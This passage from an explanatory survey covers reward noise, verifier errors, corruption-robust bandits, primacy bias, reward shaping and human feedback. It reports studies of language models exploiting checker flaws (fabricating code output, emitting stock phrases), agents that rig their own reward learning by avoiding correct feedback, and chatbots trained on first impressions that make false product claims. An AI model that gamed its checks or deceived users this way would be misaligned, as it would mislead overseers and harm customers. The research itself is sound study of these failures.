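Wang and colleagues can also estimate the error rates without access to any true rewards, provided that each action in each state always has the same true reward. For each state and action, the learner treats the most common observed reward as the true one and counts how often the other observations differ from it. If the true reward varies, the learner can't distinguish that variation from misreporting. On five Atari games, their method improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

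### Automatic checkers for language models

The same correction now applies to automatic checkers that score a language model's answers. A checker that looks for an exact answer may reject "12/36" when the key is "1/3". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, point out that correcting the rewards themselves has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts each group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1.5 and −0.17 therefore produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. They apply their corrections after this normalization instead.

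Their backward correction uses the formula above, while their forward correction needs only e₁. The forward correction multiplies the update for an accepted answer by e₁ and the update for a rejected answer by e₁ − 1. With the earlier rates, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for wrong ones. On average, training makes wrong answers less likely and applies no direct update to right ones, which moves the model in the correct direction at 0.6 times the normal speed. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, so its weights stay small even for a poor checker.

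Cai and colleagues estimate e₁ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second checker. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If TinyV reviews 60 of the rejected answers and reverses ten decisions, the estimate is 100 false negatives among 500 right answers, or e₁ = 0.2. This estimate assumes that TinyV's decisions are correct. If three of the ten reversals were mistakes, e₁ would be about 0.15.

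They trained four models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of problems. The table gives the average percentage solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rules plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
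| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rule-based checker's results. Changing the rewards of successful appeals without correcting the updates did worse than the rule-based checker alone for three of the four models, so TinyV was more useful for estimating the error rate than for changing individual scores.

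Cai and colleagues also tested a checker whose false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training reduced the smallest Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%, even though both assume constant rates. The forward correction was also less sensitive to errors in the rates given to the learner.

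### A vision model as the judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply the correction to an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, looks at the final screenshot and the instruction, then decides whether the agent completed the task. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and reserved a third of them to measure the judge's error rates against known outcomes. They then trained the agent with PPO and tested it on a separate benchmark for each system:

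| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw rewards, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw rewards, separate agents | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, separate agents | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With separate agents, the correction added 5.1 points on average, but removing bias probably doesn't explain this. Each agent had a single pair of error rates, so the correction shifted and rescaled all its rewards in the same way. As Sumyk and Kosovan note, this doesn't affect this kind of learning on average. The gain may have come from the larger scale of the rewards, or from chance, since the table has no error bars. The correction could change comparisons between tasks only for the agent that learned all three systems, where it added just 1.4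 to 2.0 points.

### How much error training tolerates

An uncorrected learner can often cope with random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a language model that gives a wrong answer with probability p. Under group-normalised training, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, so the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on Python programming, the model's accuracy also improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

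The formula also shows that whether false positives do more harm than false negatives depends on how many answers are wrong. Compare a lenient checker (e₀ = 0.6, e₁ = 0.1) with a strict one (e₀ = 0.1, e₁ = 0.6). Both have J = 0.3. When 80% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.47 for the lenient checker and 0.37 for the strict one, so the model learns about 30% faster from the strict checker. When 80% are right, the σ values swap and the model learns faster from the lenient checker.

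*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' model reached 14.6% accuracy at J = 0.3 when most of the checker's errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% for a perfect checker. These results fit the formula's prediction that false positives do more harm when most of the model's answers are wrong, as they were throughout. The result may not hold for a model that already gets most answers right.

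How much random error training can tolerate depends on how the errors are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems, sometimes reversing the test results for the whole group of answers to a problem. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40% the model did substantially worse. Reversing a whole group reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability q, the average update is 1 − 2q times the correct one. Errors in individual answers or tests were more harmful, lowering the score by about four points at a rate of only 10%, with two runs for each setting.

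Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that more training should eventually close the gap, but *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that a gap remained even when the model generated many more answers per prompt. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model lost only about four points when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Qwen results may also overstate how much noise training can tolerate. One Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points on a common test with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

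### Errors that the model can trigger

Constant error rates poorly describe a checker that the model can learn to fool. Suppose e₀ is 0.1 on average, but the checker always accepts an answer that contains a certain word. With the earlier correction, a wrong answer with that word gets a reward of 1.5 every time, while a right answer without it averages 1. As the model uses the word more often, the true e₀ rises towards 1 and J eventually becomes negative. The correction still uses 0.1 for e₀.

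In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using checkers with deliberate flaws of this kind. When the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, the model started its answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, by Gupta and Joshi's account, against 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to earn the reward by writing Python-like code, and it then invented the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

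The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and a collapse could follow even when the checker initially made very few false positives. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the model could avoid them while still giving correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English.

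Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step let the model recover from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

Natural flaws in a reward are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incomplete test suites that accepted some faulty programs and found that the share of false positives did not grow during training in any of three model families. Nearly half of the reward from these false positives still went to programs with real bugs. But Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose judge accepted standard opening phrases, and by the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

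### A budget for corruption

Designers who don't know the error rates may still be able to bound the total damage. For example, a competitor may have only enough accounts to post 21 false reports about the shop's products. A corruption budget, C, limits the sum of all changes to the rewards over T rounds, but an adversary can choose when to make them.

A standard bandit algorithm can fail even when C is small. An elimination algorithm tries the arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Suppose buyers report a success 30% of the time for A and 60% of the time for B. If each interval may miss the truth once in 1,000 cases, its half-width after n reports is √(3.8/n). After 16 reports on each product, that is 0.487. If the competitor changes every report on A to 1 and every report on B to 0, the gap of 1 is wider than the two half-widths together,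 so the algorithm drops B. This takes about 21 changes on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the shop then loses about 3,000 units of reward, because it never tries B again. (A learner can also abandon a good arm without any corruption, a later subject.)

If the shop knows C, it can slow the elimination down. A total change of C moves an average of n reports by at most C/n, so each interval needs a half-width of

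√(3.8/n) + C/n.

With C = 21 and 16 reports, this is 1.8, which is far too wide to drop B. The cost is that the algorithm takes longer to drop A. If nobody changes any reports, it needs about 400 reports on A instead of 169, which raises the loss from 51 to 120. In general, an arm that is worse by Δ survives for roughly (log T)/Δ² + C/Δ trials. Each trial costs Δ, so the regret is about

(log T)/Δ + C.

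The corruption therefore adds to the regret in proportion to C, with no multiplication by the number of rounds.

### When the budget is unknown

Lykouris and colleagues removed the need to know C in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). Their algorithm runs several copies of the elimination procedure, called layers, and in each round picks layer ℓ with probability 2⁻ℓ. The fifth layer runs in about one round in 32 and, with a corruption budget of 21, receives less than one unit of corruption on average. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses the same idea for options on a continuous scale. It limits the corruption in each layer that runs rarely enough to the order of ln(T/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This protection works only if the adversary can't predict which layer will run next.

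Faster layers learn sooner, but corrupted rewards mislead them more easily, so slower layers can override them. When a slow layer drops an arm, all faster ones drop it too. If this leaves a fast layer with no arms, the algorithm uses an arm from the next layer that still has one. This protection slows learning, because the fifth layer would need at least 10,800 rounds to collect 169 reports on each of the two products. The regret bound therefore multiplies C by the usual regret from learning.

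*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduces this penalty by never dropping an arm permanently. The algorithm works in stages and chooses arms at random, trying arms less often if they looked worse in the previous stage. It calculates new averages in each stage, so corruption in one stage gradually loses its influence. The regret bound is the usual one plus C times the number of arms, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C.

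### Less weight where the learner is uncertain

Many learners generalise across customers, so a few corrupted reports about a rare type of customer can distort predictions for others. Jiafan He and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by giving less weight to observations in unfamiliar situations. For a linear model, the weight is

w = min(1, α/u), where u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Here x is a list of numbers describing the customer and product, and Σ summarises the weighted observations so far. The uncertainty u is high when the learner has seen few similar cases, and the learner reduces the weight when u exceeds the constant α.

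With only one product and one type of customer, u is 1/√(1 + W), where W is the total weight of earlier reports. If α is 0.1, the first report gets a weight of 0.1, and new reports get full weight after about 180 reports. Suppose an adversary raises each of the first 20 reports by 1. After 180 reports, the weighted estimate is about 0.03 too high, compared with 0.11 for equal weights. If the adversary raises the last 20 instead, the weighted estimate is about 0.19 too high, which is worse than with equal weights.

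The weights limit the error from corruption regardless of when the corruption occurs. Each altered report can affect a prediction only in proportion to w times u, which is at most α, so the total error from corruption is at most αC times the uncertainty of that prediction. The designer can keep this error about as small as the error from ordinary noise by making α proportional to 1/C.

For a model with d features, He and colleagues' regret bound grows with

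d√T + dC,

apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 100, this is about 2,000. Multiplying the uncorrupted regret by C, as some earlier methods did, would give 100,000. If C is unknown, the designer can set α using a guess of about √T, and the guarantee holds as long as the true corruption stays below the guess. Chenlu Ye and colleagues extended the weighting in 2023 to nonlinear models and to tasks with several steps, again with regret that adds C instead of multiplying by it.

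This rule learns more slowly when its estimate is uncertain, whereas the Kalman filter learns fastest then. In the example with one product, a filter that gave each report full weight would move halfway to the first report, while the weighted rule moves only 9% of the way. The slower start is worthwhile if early reports may be corrupt, but it wastes information if they are merely noisy.

A budget and these weights don't help much when the learner keeps causing the corruption. If a model adds "python" to nearly every answer and the checker accepts them all, C grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. A regret bound that adds C then holds even if the model is wrong nearly every time.

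## Misleading early signals that later feedback fails to correct

Slow elimination and cautious weights protect a learner from bad early readings as long as good readings eventually reach its estimates. Sometimes good readings never reach them, even without corruption. The learner may have stopped trying the option whose rewards would correct its estimates, or its neural network may have lost the ability to learn from new data. If an agent can influence the people who judge it, its early preference can also shape the later feedback.

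### Dropping an option too soon

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better on average. A learner that knows the safe payoff tries the risky option five times, then sticks with whichever has the higher average. It drops the risky option if it sees two successes or fewer, which has a probability of

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.32.

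From then on, the learner loses 0.1 per round on average, or about 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds. All five readings were accurate. A few more would probably have revealed the mistake, but the learner no longer collects them.

This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that any process that repeats successful choices is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, because their first results can be far from their averages. They suggest that this could explain some behaviour usually attributed to risk aversion or a dislike of change. For example, the learner above is not risk-averse, but it rejects the better gamble about a third of the time.

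The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the risky option succeeded only 40% of the time, the learner would have the same 0.32 chance of preferring it after five trials. But it would then keep using the option, and could switch once its estimate fell towards 0.4. Learners therefore tend to correct overestimates and keep underestimates. If many learners each decide once whether to keep the 60% option, those who keep it end up with estimates close to 0.6, while those who drop it are left with an average estimate of 0.34. The average over all of them is 0.52.

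Comparing the options more often makes this worse. Suppose the learner checks after every trial from the fifth onwards and quits the risky option as soon as its average is below 0.5. It eventually drops the better option 53% of the time, because each check is another chance for unlucky rewards to have pulled the average below 0.5, and once the learner quits, it gets no more rewards from that option that could raise the average again.

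In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell argues that this bias also arises when a learner chooses a disappointing option less often without abandoning it. For example, if a learner tries the risky option 95 more times after a good start but only five more times after a bad one, its final estimate averages 0.56 instead of 0.6.

### Optimism and continued exploration

According to Denrell and March, the bias is weaker when learners adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory of past results. Waiting for 25 trials instead of five reduces the chance of wrongly dropping the 60% option from 0.32 to 0.15. But such learners also stay longer with bad options. If the risky option succeeds only 40% of the time, the 20 extra trials reduce the total reward by 2 units.

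A learner can also keep trying rejected options at random. Suppose it dropped the 60% option after two successes in five, but still tries it in 1% of rounds. Six more trials, which take about 600 rounds, bring the option's average above 0.5 if it succeeds at its usual rate. If the option is actually worse, with an average of 0.4, these trials reduce the total reward by only 10 units over 10,000 rounds.

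Optimism directs exploration towards options that the learner knows little about. Instead of comparing averages, the learner compares the highest values that are still plausible. A common version adds a bonus to each average,

√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. After two successes in five trials, the bonus in round 10 is 0.96, so the learner tries the risky option again. The bonus shrinks with each trial of the option and grows slowly while the learner neglects it, so no option stays abandoned for good. This is expensive when the option really is worse. If it averages 0.4, the learner will try it about 1,800 times in 10,000 rounds, at a cost of about 180 units.

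These drawbacks are acceptable in a bandit problem, where a bad choice affects only its own round, but they may not be if a mistake is permanent. If each trial of a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of wrecking a robot, a hundred exploratory trials have a 63% chance of wrecking it. Optimism is especially dangerous here because it gives the largest bonus to whatever the robot has tried least. Similarly, a person who avoids an addictive drug is better off never finding out how rewarding it feels. In such cases, a learner needs evidence it can get without taking the action, such as a simulation or other people's records.

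An adversary can also cause the hot stove effect on purpose, as the shop's competitor did by corrupting the first reports on product B.

### When the better choice looks worse at first

Some good choices always look bad at first, whereas the risky option only sometimes did. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Learning in noise*, studied such choices in a game called "Farming on Mars". One of two options pays more on every trial, but each time a player chooses it, the future payoffs of both options fall. The best strategy is to always choose the lower-paying option.

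In the version that *Effects of emotion on prospection during decision-making* describes, the payoffs are amounts of oxygen and depend on the player's last ten choices. To see the difficulty, let h be the number of those choices that went to the long-term option, and suppose the payoffs are

- long-term option: 30 + 5h
- short-term option: 50 + 5h.

A player who always takes the short-term option gets 50 per trial, and one who always takes the long-term option eventually gets 80. But a player who switches from the first strategy to the second gets 30, then 35, 40 and 45. The payoff returns to 50 on the fifth trial, and the player makes up the shortfall only after the ninth. Anyone who tries the long-term option for three or four trials has good evidence that it is worse, and will probably stop before seeing evidence that it is better.

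The payoffs alone also don't reveal what is happening. A payoff of 50 could come from the short-term option after ten short-term choices or from the long-term option after four long-term ones. Players did better when a row of ten lights on the screen tracked the state of the game. Gureckis and Love found that noise in cues of this kind greatly impaired people's ability to find the best strategy, while an equivalent amount of noise in the rewards did much less harm. (The dot-patch experiment described earlier found no such disadvantage from uncertain states, but there the state didn't depend on a person's past choices.)

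In some conditions, noisy rewards improved performance, which Gureckis and Love attribute to more exploration. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each reading of the payoffs above would make the long-term option look better in 24% of one-to-one comparisons, instead of never. This fits Denrell and March's argument that imprecise learning can protect good options from early rejection.

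More information can also make learning worse. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, showed people what the other option would have paid on each trial. In a choice between risky and safe options, this would prevent the hot stove effect, because the learner would keep seeing how the rejected option performed. In a task that set short-term gains against long-term ones, it made people much worse at maximising their total reward. The extra feedback was accurate, but it covered only immediate rewards, so people saw on every trial that the short-term option paid more.

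People can favour the short-term option even when they are learning well. Most participants in the experiment in *Melioration as rational choice* (2013) also failed to find the best strategy, but the paper's analysis shows that an unbiased learner with the same uncertainty about the task would favour the short-term option too. An option that has given smaller rewards several times in a row is usually worse, and nothing in the early rewards indicates that the long-term option is an exception.

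### Networks that stop learning from new data

An agent can also keep collecting useful data but fail to learn from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) found this in agents that use neural networks for their value estimates and policies. Such agents often train on random samples from a replay buffer of stored experiences, which gives early experiences more influence. If the agent draws one stored experience after every step for a million steps, it will use an experience from step 1,000 about seven times on average, but one from step 500,000 only about 0.7 times.

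To exaggerate the effect, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Ordinary training then resumed, but the robot had not recovered after almost a million further steps. An agent trained with a more realistic nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly on the same task.

They then gave the failed agent's stored experiences to a new agent with fresh networks. It learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The old data therefore contained enough information to learn from, although the new agent also collected data of its own. In a separate pole-balancing task, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from these successes. These agents already had the evidence they needed, unlike a learner that has dropped an option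 too soon and would benefit from more exploration.

The proposed remedy is to reset part of the network at regular intervals. The agent replaces the weights in the last few layers with new random ones, keeps its replay buffer, and continues training. Nikishin and colleagues tested this on three algorithms. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, on each benchmark's own scale:

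| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots, from sensor readings | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

These are improvements of 26%, 31% and 34%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets helped more when agents trained more on the same data. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets also helped more when targets were noisier. For SPR, they had no benefit with 3-step returns but improved performance by up to 40% with 20-step returns, which contain more random rewards for a network to overfit.

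Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful. Resets seem to work because the agent discards what it learned early but keeps the data it collected, including all the data that arrived later. Two standard ways to reduce overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly switching off units during training, did not have the same effect as resets.

Resets also have drawbacks. Performance drops sharply after each one and usually takes a few thousand steps to recover, which matters if the agent is already doing real work. The designer has to choose how often to reset. On tasks where early overfitting wasn't a problem, such as making a simulated cheetah run, resets had no major benefit.

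It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The experiments used small networks that started from random weights. A language model starts reinforcement learning with everything it has learned from text, and a full reset would erase that. PPO and GRPO also train mainly on answers the model has just written, so they reuse old experiences less than methods with a replay buffer do. Early errors can still spoil training in other ways, as they did when ByteDance's researchers started the critic as a copy of a reward model.

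### Learning a reward that the agent can influence

Even an agent that keeps exploring and adapting can protect an early preference by influencing what people later tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on what they have learned so far.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking turns out to be the right goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine does. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can select the goal by deciding whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable.

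Formally, the process assigns a probability to each possible reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all h and R,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from every point in the history onwards. The child's process fails this test. The expected reward function is the banker's if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

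An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss of reward to get an easier goal. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its reward under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

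Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

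A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ is the environment, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent updates its beliefs about μ, which in turn determine its beliefs about the reward. This is close to de Font-Reaulx's view of reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity. The child's process meets the condition if the parents always agree, because either parent then reveals the same fact.

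Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid. From the starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step costs 0.1. An agent that has not asked anyone gives each career half weight. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked:

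| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own standard | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
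| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to ask because only her actual answer changes its goal. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent knows this too and avoids them, even though the correct feedback is one step away. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its weight stays on banking, so the money is worth 5 and the agent is better off by its own standard.

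The counterfactual agent's method works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, here walking straight to the mother, and define the goal as what the agent would have learned by following it. Armstrong and colleagues give the analogy of an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward itself. If its goal is instead what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own note gives it no information about that goal.

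Protecting the later feedback from the agent requires designers to settle much more in advance. They must define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and any mistake in these definitions stays. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The protection therefore also makes it harder for people to correct the agent, a problem related to under-sculpting. The experiments show what the definitions imply for an agent that knows the rules of a 12-square grid, but they provide no evidence of how often trained systems behave like this.

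### Adding early rewards on purpose

Designers sometimes create misleading early signals when they try to help an agent learn. An untrained agent learns little from a reward that arrives only at the end of a task, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles.

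Suppose the goal is 10 metres away, and the agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching it and 1 for every metre it rides closer, but loses nothing for riding away. Riding straight to the goal earns 110. Riding 5 metres closer and then back earns 5, so 23 of these loops earn 115, and the agent can continue indefinitely. If the agent lost 1 for every metre it rode away, each loop would earn nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that indicates how promising the state seems. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

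γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. For example, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 5, 8 and 0, the extra rewards are 2.5, 2.2 and −8, and their discounted sum is 2.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = −2. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

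Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any added reward not derived from a potential may change the best policy. They traced well-known failures of shaping to such rewards, and showed how to build potentials from distances or subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

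The shop could use this rule to combine its two scores. With no discounting, the potential is 0 before the rating, equals the rating while the shop waits for the report, and returns to 0 when the report arrives. For product A, the assistant gets 0.8 when the customer rates it and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 when the report arrives a month later, for a total of 0.3. For B, it gets 0.6 and then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, for a total of 0.6. The assistant has an early signal to learn from, and B still has the higher return.

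This works only if the shop takes back every rating. Suppose one buyer in ten reports, and the shop takes back a rating only when it receives a report. The assistant then gets an average of 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, so it learns to recommend A. Episodes that end in states with different potentials cause the same problem, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer cancels out.

### The same best policy, found sooner or later

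The guarantee doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it has finished learning. During the first month, the assistant has only the ratings to learn from, so it still prefers A. Small rewards can also suggest progress when there is none. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, and γ is 0.99. The agent then receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it stands still 10 metres from the goal. If it waits forever, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting, the same total it would get from this potential by riding to the goal. But an agent that has seen only the first few steps hasn't yet learned that the totals are equal.

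Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the learner an initial expectation.

The starting state's potential can determine whether the learner ever finds the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a left door that gives a reward of 1 and a right door that gives a reward of 2, and each choice ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, the agent always picks the door with the higher estimate, and it tries the left door first. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the left door's estimate approaches 1 while the right door's stays at 0, so the agent never opens the right door. If the potential is 2.5, each door's reward is reduced by 2.5.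 The left door's estimate then falls towards −1.5, and the agent tries the right door once that estimate drops below 0. With continued learning, the estimates for the left and right doors approach −1.5 and −0.5, and the agent settles on the right door.

The right door is the best choice in both cases, as Ng and colleagues' theorem requires. The higher potential makes the agent optimistic, so whatever it tries turns out worse than expected. With the lower potential, the agent settles on the first door, which is a version of the hot stove problem.

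Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If a checker accepts every answer that contains "python", shaping leaves the best policy for that checker unchanged and may help a model find it sooner.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a humanoid robot that learns to run, notes that earlier reports of the method speeding up learning were typically limited to simple problems, namely grid worlds and systems with few variables. Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have instead relied on direct shaping rewards without the guarantee. One reason may be that people find it hard to express advice as a potential, because they have to convert an instruction such as "lean into the turn" into a number for how promising each state is.

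## Human feedback before and after the outcome is known

A shop can ask for a customer's opinion of a product before or after the customer has used it. Foresight feedback is a person's evaluation before they see the consequences, and hindsight feedback is their evaluation afterwards. Chatbots learn mostly from foresight feedback. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

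The argument for waiting until people know the outcome has four premises:

1. Outcomes reflect a person's interests better than first impressions do.
2. An agent can influence impressions more easily than outcomes.
3. Luck averages out over many outcomes.
4. People can afford the delay.

All four hold in some settings, but each can fail.

### Training a chatbot on first impressions

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two kinds of feedback in a setting much like the shop. They define the foresight value of a conversation as the utility a customer expects from it, given their beliefs when it ends. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts. The customer's beliefs determine what they buy in both cases, but they determine how good the purchase seems only when calculating the foresight value.

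Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set is worth 1 with it and −1 without it. The cheapest set has a 10% chance of having it. A customer who puts the chance at 30% buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K resolution, the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it. Foresight feedback rewards this false claim because the foresight value rises from 0 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while hindsight feedback penalises it because the hindsight value falls from 0 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

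In the experiment, each scenario offered three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Every customer had an essential requirement, and some also wanted the lowest price. Liang and colleagues scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that missed the requirement. For a suitable product, meaning one that met the requirement, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

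A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes. It compared two shops' chatbots and chose the better one, either right after the purchase decision or after learning how the purchase turned out. In the "partial hindsight" version, it learned only about the product it had bought. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They used these to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested the trained models on 1,200 other scenarios. Some runs used PPO, and others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model.

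The results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

| Feedback | Algorithm | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| First impressions | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
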